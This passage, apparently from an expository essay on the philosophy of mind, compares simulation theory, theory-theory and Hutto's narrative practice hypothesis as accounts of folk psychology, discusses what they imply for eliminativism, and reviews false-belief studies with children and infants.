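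Gordon gives a similar account of how people report their own beliefs. If someone asks Anna whether she believes there is a visitor, she considers whether there is one and, if she concludes that there is, says that she believes so. She does not have to look inside herself. Gordon calls this an "ascent routine", and Anna could learn to follow it before she knew what a belief was. To report what someone else believes, she answers the question about the world from within a simulation of that person. According to an older version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gordon reverses Goldman's order. Goldman thinks people need the concept of belief before they can attribute beliefs by simulation, whereas Gordon thinks only people who can simulate can understand what it means to say that someone believes something.

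In 1986 Gordon proposed that "Smith believes that Dewey won the election" means much the same as "Let's do a Smith simulation. Ready? Dewey won the election." (Dewey lost to Truman in 1948, so the last sentence is false outside the simulation.) Stich and Nichols say they are not sure they understand this proposal, and Gordon admitted that it needed much more development.

Heal is less concerned with mechanisms. In her view, people who think about someone's thoughts have to think about the same subject matter themselves, and she calls doing so "co-cognition". To work out what Anna will conclude from the knocking, her friend thinks about knocks, doors and visitors. Heal takes the need for co-cognition to be an a priori truth, knowable without experiments. She is wary of saying that one mechanism in the head imitates another, because a theory-theorist could reply that the imitating mechanism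 has tacit knowledge of how the other works.

Heal is mainly interested in how people understand others as rational. According to Michael, she thinks that no theory of rationality could replace people's own sense of what is reasonable. Suppose the friend wants to predict what a detective will conclude from a muddy boot, a stopped clock and a missing letter. He has no list of rules for what such evidence supports, so he must weigh it himself. Heal reserves simulation mainly for cases like this, in which a person's thoughts are rationally connected, and she allows that people use theories elsewhere. Her proposal is about how people use some of a person's thoughts to work out other thoughts that person has, so it seems to assume that they already know what a thought is.

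### Quirks that nobody expects

Stich and Nichols test whether people predict others by simulation or by theory, using quirks in human decision-making that people don't know about. A person who simulates should reproduce such a quirk, because his own decision-making has it too. In the same way, an engineer who tests a model in a wind tunnel can correctly predict behavior that she didn't expect, even though her theory of flight is incomplete. A person who relies on a theory will miss any quirk that the theory leaves out. Stich and Nichols therefore looked for quirks that people fail to predict, and found several in the work of social psychologists.

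In one experiment, an experimenter in a shopping mall asked people to rate the quality of garments such as nightgowns, and let them keep the one they chose. The garments were identical, but people strongly preferred those furthest to the right. Virtually all of them denied that position had influenced them, and some seemed worried about the experimenter's sanity. People who hear about the experiment usually expect that they would find the garments much alike and pick one at random.

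Another example comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who studied an office lottery with one-dollar tickets. The seller handed some buyers a ticket and let others choose their own. On the morning of the lottery, he tried to buy the tickets back. Buyers who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for those who had not. When Stich described the two situations to large classes of undergraduates and asked what they would do, almost nobody predicted such a difference.

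Lee Ross and his colleagues convinced people that they were very good at telling real suicide notes from fakes, then showed them that the evidence for this was made up. People still believed they had the talent. Observers who had watched both the deception and its exposure believed it even more strongly. A generation of social psychologists had deceived their subjects on the assumption that explaining the deception would remove such false beliefs.

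Theory-theory fits either result of this test. If Stich's students had predicted the ticket prices correctly, a theory-theorist could have said that the students' theory happened to cover such cases. The students' mistakes therefore count against simulation, but we learn little from them about what theory they were using.

The students also heard only a short description, which may have left out whatever made the buyers value their tickets. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, ran a more careful version of the test. They repeated the lottery with American subjects and again found that those who chose a ticket asked for more. Other people, drawn at random from the same pool, watched a videotape of the tickets being distributed, a grammar exercise that filled the time, and the request for a selling price. These observers had the same answer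 sheets and tried to predict what the person on the tape would write, including the price, but they did not predict that people who chose their tickets would ask for more.

Then Anton Kühberger, Josef Perner and two colleagues ran four experiments to reproduce the difference in price. None succeeded, as the blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) reports. Kühberger's group suggested that the two published successes might be exceptions among many unpublished failures.

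Nichols and colleagues replied that the new subjects were presumably Austrian, and that culture might affect how much control people feel they have. They also cited an experiment by Camille Wortman in which a marble drawn from a coffee can containing two determined which prize a person would get. People who drew the marble themselves, without looking, felt they had more influence over the result than people whose marble was drawn by the experimenter. Their main reply was that the effect does not have to be common or easy to produce, because their own subjects showed it and an observer who simulates should reproduce whatever those subjects did.

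This reply works only if the difference in price came from the way people make decisions. If it was a chance difference between two groups, nobody could have predicted it by any method, and the observers' failure to do so is not evidence for or against simulation. Four failed attempts to repeat the result make chance a more likely explanation. The lottery ticket result is therefore weak evidence against simulation, though it remains the best-known example.

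An experiment with coffee mugs is more convincing. People tend to ask much more for an object they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler showed a university class a mug with the school's logo. They asked roughly half the students to imagine owning it and to say, for 40 amounts from 25 cents to $10, whether they would keep the mug or trade it. Then they gave every student a mug and offered the same choices with real money. In one group, the students had predicted that they would trade for $3.73 on average, but they then wanted $5.40. Students who had made no prediction wanted $6.46. The students were predicting their own decisions, so their error could not have come from a difference between their own mind and someone else's.

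### Wrong inputs

Simulation theorists can still say that the students used the right system but gave it the wrong inputs. Nichols and colleagues find this implausible. They argue that pretending to own a mug one has just examined should be one of the easiest things to do, and that if pretending fails even here, it is a mystery why everyday predictions are so often correct. *Simulation Theory* answers that people do fail at such tasks, citing research by Loewenstein and others in which people's present situation distorted how they imagined other people's situations or their own future ones.

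The answer is more plausible if we separate beliefs from feelings. A student can easily pretend that she owns the mug, but pretending may not give her the slight attachment that comes from having it on her desk. If that attachment is what raises the price, her simulation leaves out the cause. People should then predict badly when an action depends on feelings that are hard to call up at will, and well when it depends on beliefs and plain aims, as Anna's walk to the door does. This would explain why most everyday predictions succeed even though people misjudge the mug prices.

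However, if simulation theorists could blame the inputs for every mistake, no experiment would count against their theory. They need independent evidence that an input was wrong. Loewenstein's research provides some in the case of the mugs. In the case of the garments, they can say that hearing about a row of nightgowns is different from looking along one. That is reasonable, but so far it is only a guess.

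The shoppers' choice of garments is a smaller problem for those who, like Heal, limit simulation to rational connections between thoughts. A preference for whatever lies furthest to the right does not follow rationally from anything the shoppers believed, so this view gives no reason to expect people to predict it by simulation. Heal denied that evidence of this kind could decide between the two theories. According to the older encyclopedia entry, the force of the criticism is also "unclear" because of problems with the experiments and their interpretation.

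### Why most people now accept a mixture

Neither method seems able to do everything alone. Before the friend can simulate Anna, he has to know that she can't see the shutter and that people don't usually know about things they have had no chance to learn. The diners use what they know about dour men. Goldman himself suggests that people may first simulate what they would do and then correct for known differences between themselves and the other person. If Anna is much more timid than her friend, he may decide in his simulation to open the door, then correct his prediction because he remembers that she never does.

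Theory-theorists have a similar problem with the detective, because a theory that predicted his conclusion would have to contain everything people know about boots, clocks and letters, and about what follows from what. It is much easier for the friend to think about the evidence himself and assume that the detective will reach the same conclusion. Even Nichols and Stich conceded by 2003 that people most naturally perform some tasks by something like simulation.

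Emotions provide further evidence for simulation. Goldman and Chandra Sripada reviewed studies of patients whose brain damage had left them less able to experience fear, disgust or anger. These patients also had trouble recognising the same emotion in others' faces, although they still understood what the emotion was. If people recognised disgust by applying a theory of disgust, the patients should have been able to recognise it, since they still had the theory. This suggests that people recognise an emotion partly by having a trace of it themselves. But recognising an emotion in this way does not require pretend beliefs or a decision, so a person might do so and still use a theory to predict what Anna will do.

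Partly for this reason, Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, stopped asking which theory is correct. They argue that "simulation" has become a label for many processes with little in common. Some of these clearly exist. For instance, a person can predict whether other English speakers will find a sentence odd by noticing whether it seems odd to her. It remained controversial whether people also feed pretend beliefs into an off-line decision-making system, as in the five steps above.

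In a mixture, people would store at least some generalisations about what others know and want, and those generalisations could be false.

### No theory, so no false theory

In 1992, Stich and Nichols thought that simulation theory, if true, would defeat eliminativism. Gordon and Goldman had each drawn a similar conclusion. If people understand one another by simulation, they have no theory of the mind, so their everyday explanations cannot rest on a false one. Stich and Nichols compared the argument to "philosophical jujitsu" because it turns the eliminativists' own method against them. Eliminativists reject beliefs as posits of a false theory, and simulation theorists can reject folk psychology on the same grounds, as a posit of theory-theory.

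Stich and Nichols thought simulation theory was false, so they did not accept the conclusion. They accepted only that it would follow if the theory were true. A year later, Stich and Ravenscroft withdrew even that claim. Stich says Ravenscroft persuaded him to change his mind, and that other philosophers, including Gerard O'Brien and Ian Hunt, reached much the same objection at about the same time.

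Stich and Ravenscroft argue that simulation theory rules out folk psychology only on the internal reading, because it is about the mechanism in people's heads. People who simulate can still accept the platitudes, such as the one about ordering a beer. The platitudes could also be false however people make their predictions. Stich and Ravenscroft conclude that if simulation theory is true, eliminativists have to adopt the external reading, which is a much more modest result than the "jazzy claim" that eliminativism is finished.

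If people predict one another by simulation, the platitudes about the mind are like a grammarian's rule that no speaker follows. People could give up all of them and predict one another as well as before. But this success would not show that beliefs exist, because people can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about what produces it.

Simulation theory also weakens the argument from success. If people predict each other by simulation, their predictions come true because their minds are alike, whether or not folk psychology is true. A model in a wind tunnel behaves like the plane even if the engineer watching it has a false theory of flight. Eliminativists would no longer have to explain how a false theory could make so many true predictions, because the predictions would not come from a theory.

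### Inputs that are not beliefs

In the second step of the simulation, as described, the friend feeds a pretend belief and a pretend desire into their own decision-making system. William Ramsey, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines that this description is wrong because the system takes in states of some other kind, which people mistake for beliefs and desires. Simulation would still work, because the friend and Anna have the same kind of system and feed it the same kind of state. But people's idea of how minds work would be so far off that eliminativists would be right. Ramsey admits that the case is speculative.

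Success in predicting others puts some limits on how mistaken talk of beliefs could be. For the simulation to work, a knock and a ringing telephone have to put people in different states, and the state caused by the knock has to combine with others to send them to the door. Such a state already fits many of the platitudes about belief, and on Lewis's definition a near-fit is enough. For this to be a case of elimination, the states would have to lack something that people regard as essential to belief. For example, they might not be about anything, and so be neither true nor false. The friend would then be wrong to say that Anna had mistaken the shutter for a visitor, though right that she would get up.

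The limits are weaker if there is no single decision-making system. In one of the imaginary worlds used to test Lewis's definition, hundreds of separate systems produce people's behaviour, and one of them takes people to the door after a knock. If the friend in that world imagined the knock, his own door-going system would start up without moving his legs, and he would correctly expect Anna to go. He would then explain that she thinks someone is there and wants to know who it is, which would be false because nobody in that world has beliefs or desires. The success of simulation therefore does not rule out such a world.

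### Whether Gordon's version escapes

In Ramsey's case, people make a mistake when they classify the inputs. Goldman's version is open to this mistake because his simulator has to recognise his own states by introspection, which could mislabel them. Heal's version assumes from the start that people have thoughts about doors and visitors. But Gordon's simulator need not classify anything. In his pretence, someone is at the door and it is time to look, so he expects Anna to look. He does this without using the concept of belief, so he cannot misapply it. Gordon's account of how people *predict* one another therefore contains no claim about beliefs for an eliminativist to refute.

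People also *say* what others believe, and Gordon's translation is supposed to cover this. They treat "Anna believes that someone is at the door" as a statement. If another guest replies, "No, she thinks it's the shutter", the two disagree about Anna. People also say "If Anna thinks someone is there, she'll look", which invites nobody to pretend anything. But "Let's do an Anna simulation" is an invitation, and invitations are neither true nor false. If the sentence about what Anna believes were only an invitation followed by some make-believe, it could not be false either.

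Gordon could say that they disagree about which simulation fits Anna, but it is not clear what "fits" means. A simulation might fit if it leads people to expect the right behaviour. Anna would then count as believing that someone is there even in the world of many systems, and hardly any discovery about the brain could show otherwise. This would bring Gordon close to Horgan and Graham's undemanding reading of folk psychology, and he would share their difficulty with the employer who has two motives for dismissing someone, because someone simulating either motive might predict the same dismissal. Alternatively, a simulation might fit Anna only if she is in an inner state like the one it produces in the simulator. An eliminativist can then deny that she is in any such state, or that the state is a belief.

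The ascent routine does not protect Anna's reports about herself either. In the world of many systems, she could consider whether someone is at the door, say "yes", and add "I believe so", all without the routine checking whether she was in any particular state. Gordon might answer that "I believe that someone is there" is only a cautious way of saying that someone is there. But when the noise turns out to be the shutter and the landing is empty, people take her to have been wrong about the visitor but right that she believed there was one. So her report must be about her as well as the landing, and what it says about her could be false.

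A person who predicted others only as Gordon describes, and never said what anyone thought, would have no beliefs about beliefs for an eliminativist to correct. Anna's friend, however, says that she went to the peephole because she thought someone was there, and he means this as the reason she went.

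## The narrative practice hypothesis: learning reasons from stories

According to both theory-theory and simulation theory, Anna's friend silently works out why she went to the peephole. He could also ask her. Daniel Hutto thinks that people usually learn one another's reasons by asking, and that philosophers have paid too little attention to this.

Hutto proposes in *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis* (2007) that children learn what it is to act for a reason by sharing stories with adults, and he develops the proposal in his book *Folk Psychological Narratives* (2008). Deborah Tollefsen points out in her review of the book that he makes two claims. The first is that storytelling is how children come to understand reasons. The second is that what they learn is a skill in giving and following accounts of why people acted. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, because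 children might learn a theory from stories.

### From believing and wanting to having a reason

Hutto uses "folk psychology" narrowly, to mean the practice of making sense of actions in terms of reasons. He takes a reason to consist of at least a belief and a desire that fit together, even if an explanation states only one of them.

To follow such an explanation, a person needs a practical grasp of belief and desire and of the contents they can have. She must also know how beliefs and desires combine with each other and with perceptions and emotions, and how to allow for someone's character and circumstances. Hutto tries to explain only these last two abilities. He thinks his rivals assume people know how beliefs and desires combine, and say nothing about how people allow for character and circumstances.

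By about two, children know that people want different things, and they can guess that someone who likes yoghurt will reach for it. Some years later they pass the false-belief task, which tests whether a child expects someone to act on a belief that the child knows is false. Many psychologists consider a child's theory of mind complete once the child passes this task.

Hutto disagrees. A child can attribute beliefs with a simple rule, such as "if he sincerely says it, he believes it". But to understand that a man eats yoghurt for breakfast *because* he believes it will make him healthy, she also has to see that he wants to be healthy, and that the belief and desire together led him to eat it. Hutto says children who have just mastered the concept of belief have all the ingredients for a cake but not the instructions for mixing them.

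### What a story teaches

Hutto's main example is the psychologist Angeline Lillard's summary of Little Red Riding Hood. The girl wants her sick grandmother to feel better and thinks a basket of treats will help, so she takes one through the woods. She sees the wolf in bed and falsely believes it is her grandmother. When she realises her mistake, she runs away because she knows wolves can hurt people. In a few sentences, a belief and a desire lead to an action, a misleading appearance produces a false belief, and knowledge produces fear.

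Children take part in the storytelling. Adults put on voices, add motives that the text leaves out, ask "Why do you think she did that?", and correct the answer. Alvin Goldman had objected to theory-theory on the grounds that few children have mothers who recite the platitudes of folk psychology. Hutto replies that nobody needs to recite them, because children see them applied in one story after another.

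Hutto thinks the pattern is easy to detect. If we replaced "wants", "thinks" and "believes" in the summary with meaningless symbols, we could still see that someone acts when they are in one state towards a result and in another towards the proposition that the action will produce it. Lewis made a similar substitution to define "belief" and "desire". Hutto uses his to argue that children don't need an inborn theory, since the stories already contain the structure they have to learn. He adds that simple connectionist networks have learned harder patterns in grammar.

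The argument depends on which version of the story children hear. Lillard wrote her summary for psychologists and filled it with mental verbs. Tollefsen looked through her children's books and found few mental terms other than names of emotions. Curious George climbs trees and goes to the pizza place, but the books rarely state his reasons.

Stories also show children what varies from person to person. A suspicious character will draw conclusions that a trusting one would not. Theorists usually cover such differences with the phrase "other things being equal". A thirsty man who believes there is water in the fridge downstairs will go and get it, other things being equal, but he may stay upstairs if he has just quarrelled with his brother and can hear him in the kitchen. Hutto thinks that much of the everyday skill lies in knowing which such details matter, and that an account of folk psychology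 without this is incomplete.

### Asking instead of inferring

Hutto thinks that people explain actions by beliefs and desires much less often than philosophers suppose. In most routine dealings, they rely on familiar roles and rules, and respond directly to others' actions and facial expressions. Anna's friend may expect her to get up at a knock because he is used to people answering doors. On this account, he doesn't need a theory, a simulation or a story to expect that.

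People want a reason when someone does something odd. Suppose Anna goes to the peephole, stands there for a minute without opening the door, and tiptoes back. Her friend asks what she is doing. Anna whispers that she thought the landlord was at the door, owes him two months' rent, and hoped he would go away.

Her answer gives a belief and a desire, but also the history that makes them intelligible. It shows that creeping about was fairly sensible, or at least forgivable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such explanations "normalizing", and reports that on Hutto's hypothesis the main function of folk psychology is to understand and justify actions in this way. Her friend might reply that she should have asked the landlord for more time, which is a natural response to a justification but would be a strange one to a hypothesis about what caused her legs to move.

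If Anna's friend had not asked why she was tiptoeing, he would have had to choose among many possible stories. She might have been hiding from a neighbour, or playing a joke on him. Hutto thinks that such guesses often fail, especially when people most need them, because an action that is easy to explain rarely needs explaining. A person who asks also gets an answer that addresses what puzzles him. Hutto therefore regards working out someone's reasons from a distance as a secondary use of folk psychology. He also denies that explanation is prediction in reverse. The friend understood the tiptoeing once Anna explained it, though he could not have predicted it.

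Asking people for their reasons is not always more accurate than guessing. The participants in Nisbett's experiments were confident but wrong about what had influenced their behaviour, and outsiders who guessed did no worse. Hutto grants that people's own accounts can be wrong. He could add that the influences in those experiments were not reasons, and so fall outside folk psychology as he understands it. But the participants offered their answers as reasons, and neither they nor their listeners could tell that the answers were wrong.

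Historians and juries often cannot ask people why they acted, or cannot trust the answer, so they have to infer the reasons. Hutto's view allows for this, because such inference can be a secondary use of talk about beliefs and desires and still be important. A jury may be trying to infer the account an honest defendant would have given.

McGeer and Zawidzki's mindshaping view also makes theorising about minds secondary. But while Hutto takes Anna's account mainly to make sense of what she has already done, they think its more important effect is on what she does next. Once she has said that she can't face the landlord, she may feel some pressure to keep avoiding him, and her friend may tease her if she strolls to the door next time. The two views could both be right, since a parent who asks why Red Riding Hood brought a basket may be teaching the child both what reasons are and which ones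 are respectable. An eliminativist could accept that people come to live up to the accounts they give, and say that only their behaviour had changed.

### Whether a child needs the concept of belief first

Children may already need the understanding that stories are supposed to give them. A child who does not know what a belief is, for example, will not see that Red Riding Hood mistakes the wolf for her grandmother. Schlicht (2010) raises this objection in a review of *Folk Psychological Narratives* and gives Hutto's answer that following stories takes imagination and a practical grasp of the attitudes, but not a theory. Hutto (2007) acknowledges that he assumes children already have a basic grasp of belief and desire, and he explains elsewhere how they get it. On his account, stories teach children only how beliefs and desires work together, so the account is not circular.

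However, this makes the hypothesis more modest. Tollefsen suspects that Hutto has changed the subject by using "theory of mind" for a richer ability than the one his opponents were discussing. A psychologist who thinks the concept of belief is inborn could accept that people learn from their culture how to tell good stories about reasons. Hutto has a fair point against anyone who treats passing the false-belief task as the whole of folk psychology. But an eliminativist denies that there are beliefs, and the stories do not explain the concept of belief.

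Tollefsen also argues that if the text of the Curious George books doesn't state George's reasons, the child must learn about them from the adult who asks questions and corrects the answers. She concludes that people, rather than texts, teach children to understand reasons. Hutto can accept most of this, because his hypothesis was always about storytelling *with* adults, and he counts gossip and casual conversation as narratives. But if any talk about why someone did something counts as a story, it is hard to find a child who grew up without stories, so the hypothesis is hard to test.

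Schlicht distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. In the weak version, stories are one influence among several, which theory-theorists and simulation theorists could accept. Hutto wants the strong version, in which stories are the normal route and children need no further mechanism. In *The narrative practice hypothesis: clarifications and implications* (2008), he says that his account competes directly with theory theory and simulation theory to explain the core structure of the ability to understand reasons. The strong version implies that children who hear few stories should have trouble understanding reasons, and only studies of children could settle whether they do. In his book, Hutto admits that he has no precise data on how many stories children hear, and Tollefsen doubts that most children have adults who regularly read to them and discuss what they have read.

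### A skill, or a theory that stories teach

Hutto agrees that folk psychology has a "core framework" with rules for how the attitudes interact. Schlicht asks why we should not call such a framework a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Søren Overgaard and John Michael similarly object that the hypothesis can work only if children acquire a theory of mind from the stories, and not just practical know-how. If they are right, Hutto has described how a theory is taught, and theory-theorists could welcome his account.

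Hutto answers that a structured set of rules need not be a theory. Cricket and chess have rules, and a person has to know how the pieces or players relate to one another to understand any of them, but both games rest on convention. He uses the comparison only to make this point about structure, and doesn't think that folk psychology is a game.

He also argues from the order in which children learn. If "desire" got its whole meaning from its place in a network of principles, as some theory-theorists think, a child could not understand desire before she understood belief. But children understand desire first, then belief, and then reasons. This argument is weaker than the first. Theory-theorists such as Gopnik and Wellman think that children hold a series of theories, so they can say that a two-year-old has an earlier concept of desire, which changes as her theory grows.

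For his remaining argument, Hutto cites reports that some autistic people work out what others think by applying principles they have memorised. Temple Grandin, who has described doing this, says she feels like an anthropologist on Mars. Hutto says that such people remain awkward with others, and concludes that knowing the principles is different from having the skill. (Some advocates of neurodiversity reject this description of autism as the lack of an ability that other people have.) If he is right, the skill involves more than a set of principles, but ordinary people might still have the principles too. Similarly, a good doctor has skills that she could not have learned from a textbook, but she still relies on a theory of disease.

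The dispute is partly about what children store. Hutto says that they do not extract general rules from the stories, and he suggests that a pattern-recognising network could account for what they learn. This puts him near the last two rows of the table drawn from Stich and Ravenscroft's paper. In those rows, the folk psychology in people's heads contains no statements that could be false, though it may still presuppose something false.

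### People before there were stories

One objection to Hutto's hypothesis is that people surely explained one another's actions before anyone told fairy tales. Hutto has already answered this, since he also counts ordinary conversation as narrative practice. If people never talked about why anyone did anything, he denies that they explained actions by reasons at all. They would have got by, as he thinks people mostly still do, by responding directly to one another.

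To show how the practice could have begun, Hutto rewrites Sellars's myth. In his version, people already make plans by reasoning from what they believe and want, and they tell an audience about the plans they carried out. After hearing enough of these accounts, Jones understands what it is to act for a reason and can apply the idea to others. He models reasons on narratives, whereas Sellars's Jones modelled thoughts on speech. Hutto describes his Jones as an attentive listener rather than a creative genius. Hutto does not claim that this happened. He guesses that the practice arose late in prehistory, and cites the psychologist Katherine Nelson's view that people began to use language for narrative only about 35,000 years ago.

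In this myth the narrators have beliefs and desires before anyone explains actions by them. So in the first narratives they were reporting something that was already going on, and they could have been wrong about it. If their plans had not led to their actions, Jones would have learned a well-organised framework from them and applied it skilfully, but everything he said with it would have been false. Hutto does not discuss this possibility.

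### Whether a practice can be refuted

People can abandon a practice without refuting a theory. They gave up duelling, for example, which was cruel and stupid but not false. If folk psychology is a practice of giving accounts, people might likewise give it up because it does its job badly, for instance by leading courts to trust confident liars.

Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis considerably weakens Churchland's case, because Hutto rejects the first premise of that case, that folk psychology is an empirical theory. The charge that folk psychology has stagnated is also much weaker, because nobody thinks a practice such as apologising is discredited if people do it no better than they did in the time of Sophocles.

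But people who take part in this practice make statements. "She went to the peephole because she thought the landlord was there" seems to report a fact about Anna. It would be false if she had known all along that the noise came from the shutter, and had made up the story about the landlord because she was embarrassed at being so jumpy. Hutto writes of gaining a "true understanding" of why someone acted, and he warns that guesses often miss the right explanation, so he accepts that accounts of reasons can be true or false. He does not ask what this implies for eliminativism, but we can work some of it out.

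How people learn to explain actions by reasons makes no difference to whether their explanations are true. Suppose one of Anna's neighbours learned about reasons from bedtime stories and another memorised rules from a book. Both say that she went because she thought the landlord was there, and both are wrong if she has never believed anything.

Fairy tales also teach children about witches. A child who knows several such tales can say what a witch would probably do if she ran an ice-cream shop, and can adjust the answer for a vain or lazy witch. The child learned to do this well from stories, with an adult there to answer questions, even though witches don't exist. Adults tell her that witches are made up and don't say the same about beliefs, but adults once seriously claimed that some of their neighbours were witches.

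Whether Anna has beliefs therefore depends on what it takes for an account of her reasons to be true. It might be enough that she would sincerely give the account and that it makes good sense of what she did, given her history. This is close to Horgan and Graham's undemanding reading of folk psychology, and it has the same trouble with the employer who had two motives for dismissing someone. He may sincerely say that he dismissed her for being late, and his story may make perfect sense, but people may still suspect that he acted on the other motive.

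The alternative is that an account is true only if the belief and the desire actually led to the action. This fits the way people talk about the employer, but it again allows the eliminativist to argue that such accounts are false because beliefs and desires don't exist.

Hutto's account also weakens the argument that folk psychology's success is evidence of its truth. He thinks people mostly predict one another without folk psychology and are unreliable when they guess at one another's reasons, so it succeeds much less than the argument assumes. A defender could point instead to how well people understand one another when they exchange reasons, but a listener can be entirely satisfied with a false explanation.

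### What Hutto says about eliminativism

In *The Presence of Mind*, an early magazine article, Hutto answered eliminativists without mentioning narratives. He granted that beliefs will probably not appear in physics, but pointed out that lightning bolts don't either. A physicist predicting exactly how every particle in a storm would move would have to stop talking about lightning, and one doing the same for Anna would have to stop talking about Anna. Hutto concluded that physics does not compete with folk psychology.

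He also insisted that reasons are causes. "I thought he was poking fun at me" explains what made someone throw a punch, even if it doesn't describe a mechanism. Hutto considers it a different kind of causal explanation, one that cites a person's history and purposes.

The comparison with lightning is a good reply to the complaint that beliefs are missing from physics. It doesn't answer Ramsey and colleagues, who argue that if certain networks model memory correctly, there are no separate beliefs at any level of description. Meteorologists can say what a lightning bolt is, and their account agrees well enough with what everyone else means by the word.

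In his later work Hutto objects to comparing the everyday practice with science at all. He writes in a footnote to the 2007 paper that the practice cannot usefully be compared with the promises of a scientific psychology. In *Presumptuous naturalism*, Hutto (2011) criticises philosophers who presume that everyday practices contain implicit folk theories and who try to state those theories by listing what everyone finds obvious. Lewis did roughly this with the platitudes.

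In *Fictionalism about folk psychology*, Hutto (2013) advises defenders of folk psychology to show that the eliminativists' threats are unjustified rather than retreat to the position that beliefs are useful fictions. He also finds it plausible that everyday explanations rest on interpretative, narrative practices that are not scientific, "just as they appear to be".

So Hutto is not an eliminativist, but he does not claim in these works that calling folk psychology a practice protects beliefs from elimination. His advice seems to assume that "there are no beliefs" makes sense but that nobody has given a good enough reason to accept it. This is easier to defend than the claim that a practice could never be wrong about what exists, but it means he has to answer the eliminativists' arguments one at a time.

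### Minds without content

Hutto and the philosopher Erik Myin have also argued that basic minds have no content. This could look like another argument for eliminativism, because common sense treats beliefs as true or false, and a state without content can be neither.

On Schlicht's reading of the 2008 book, Hutto holds that a state has content only if it represents things as being a certain way, and so can be true or false. Hutto thinks this requires language. Babies and animals can direct themselves at things and respond to them flexibly without representing them in this sense. A bee's dance guides other bees to nectar, but on Hutto's view it does not represent the nectar as being in a particular place. Hutto (2013) applies the same idea to belief in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*. On this account, the most basic kind of believing, which people share with other animals, has no content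 that could be true or false. Propositional attitudes are a further kind that depends on language.

The two positions broadly fit together. Hutto denies that basic minds have content but accepts that the beliefs and desires of people who can talk have it, and these are the ones that figure in reasons. *Limited engagements and narrative extensions* presents the narrative account as a complement to theories of mind that do without representations, because those theories cannot explain how people make sense of reasons. If neuroscientists found nothing with content in Anna's brain, it seems Hutto could welcome the discovery and still say that Anna thought the landlord was at the door, because the belief would belong to Anna, who can speak, and not to some part of her brain.

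The works discussed here leave some tensions in Hutto's view unresolved. People say that a dog thinks the cat is up the tree, and that the dog is wrong because the cat has jumped down. If dogs have no states that can be true or false, this is not literally correct, and neither is much of what people say about babies and pets. Hutto would then be committed to a limited kind of elimination. He seems to have moved towards it over time, because in the early article he credited sticklebacks with beliefs that could be mistaken, as when a male attacks a painted piece of wood.

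Anna's walk to the door raises another difficulty, because on Hutto's view people do most everyday things without propositional attitudes. When she heard the knock, she may have got up much as a cat turns its head towards a noise, and put her thought about the landlord into words only when her friend asked. In that case she would have had the belief, but it would not be why she went. Many explanations of routine actions could be false in this way, even though beliefs exist.

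Schlicht's main criticism of the book is that Hutto has no persuasive account of how creatures that direct themselves at things without any mental content come to have thoughts that are true or false. If they can't make that transition, either some content existed before language, contrary to Hutto's view of basic minds, or content never arises and nobody believes anything. Hutto answers that children gain content by mastering a public language. But the sentences of that language must mean something, and he can't say that they get their meaning from thoughts people had before they could speak. Boghossian raised much the same problem for eliminativists when he asked how sentences could have content if beliefs have none.

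## What studies of children and cultures show

If children learn about reasons from stories, a child who grows up with little conversation should be slow to understand why people act as they do, but if her theory of mind is inborn, she should do about as well as other children. Psychologists have tested predictions like these since the 1980s, mostly by finding out when children first understand that someone can believe something false.

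### Maxi's chocolate

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the standard test in 1983. Maxi, a puppet, has some chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to another cupboard while he is out. When he comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for it. Maxi's belief has to be false because, if the chocolate had stayed where it was, a child with no idea of belief could answer correctly just by saying where the chocolate is.

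According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of the children between three and four answered correctly. Wimmer and Perner reported correct answers from 57 per cent of those between four and six and 86 per cent of those between six and nine.

In 2001 Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined results from 178 studies covering 591 conditions. The youngest children scored below chance because they kept naming the place where the object really was, while older preschoolers scored above chance. Some changes to the task, such as presenting the move as a trick on the character, raised scores, but children still improved with age.

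Theory-theorists disagree about what changes at around four. Those who compare children to scientists say the child has replaced her theory with a better one. Others think she has had the same theory since infancy, and that three-year-olds fail the test because it also requires memory, language and enough self-control not to say where the chocolate is. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill propose that people have two theories. The first is fast but limited, and babies already use it. The second, which includes the full concept of belief, develops at three or four, and from then on people use both.

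A simulation theorist can say that three-year-olds already put themselves in Maxi's place but cannot keep their own knowledge out of the pretence. When they imagine looking for the chocolate, they imagine going to the cupboard where they know it is. On this account, children get better at controlling their pretence at around four, rather than acquiring a new theory.

Hutto does not need to explain this change, because he thinks that children bring the concept of belief to stories and learn from them how beliefs work together with desires. Apperly and Butterfill's summary of the research partly supports him. They report that even children who pass the test struggle to understand how people acquire beliefs, how beliefs interact with desires, and how someone with a false belief will feel. But theory-theorists can reply that these children's theory is still developing.

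Another version of the task tests Goldman's kind of simulation more directly. An experimenter shows a child a sweet tube, which turns out to contain pencils, and asks what another child will think is inside. Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington also asked children what they themselves had thought before the tube was opened. Many three-year-olds said "pencils", though they had said "sweets" a minute earlier. Wellman, Cross and Watson found that children had about as much trouble with their own false beliefs as with other people's. This is surprising if children know their own beliefs by introspection and use them to understand others.

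Goldman could reply that introspection reveals only what someone thinks now, so the children were failing to remember. He could also point to how children talk. Zimmer (2025) reports in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* that children use words for their own mental states before they use them for other people's. However, a child who says "I want" and "I know" early may just have more reason to talk about herself.

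### Where babies look

In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that infants of 15 months already expect people to act on false beliefs. The infants watched an actor hide a toy in one of two boxes, then saw the toy move to the other box while she could not see. They looked longer if she reached for the box that now held the toy than if she reached for the one where she had left it. Onishi and Baillargeon took the longer looks to mean the infants had expected her to reach for the wrong box.

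Two years later, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra measured where two-year-olds looked before someone acted. While an actor watched, a puppet hid a ball in one of two boxes. The actor then turned away, and the puppet took the ball away. When she turned back, most of the children looked towards the box where she would think the ball was. Because the ball was gone, its actual location could not explain where they looked. But the reported data came from only 20 children.

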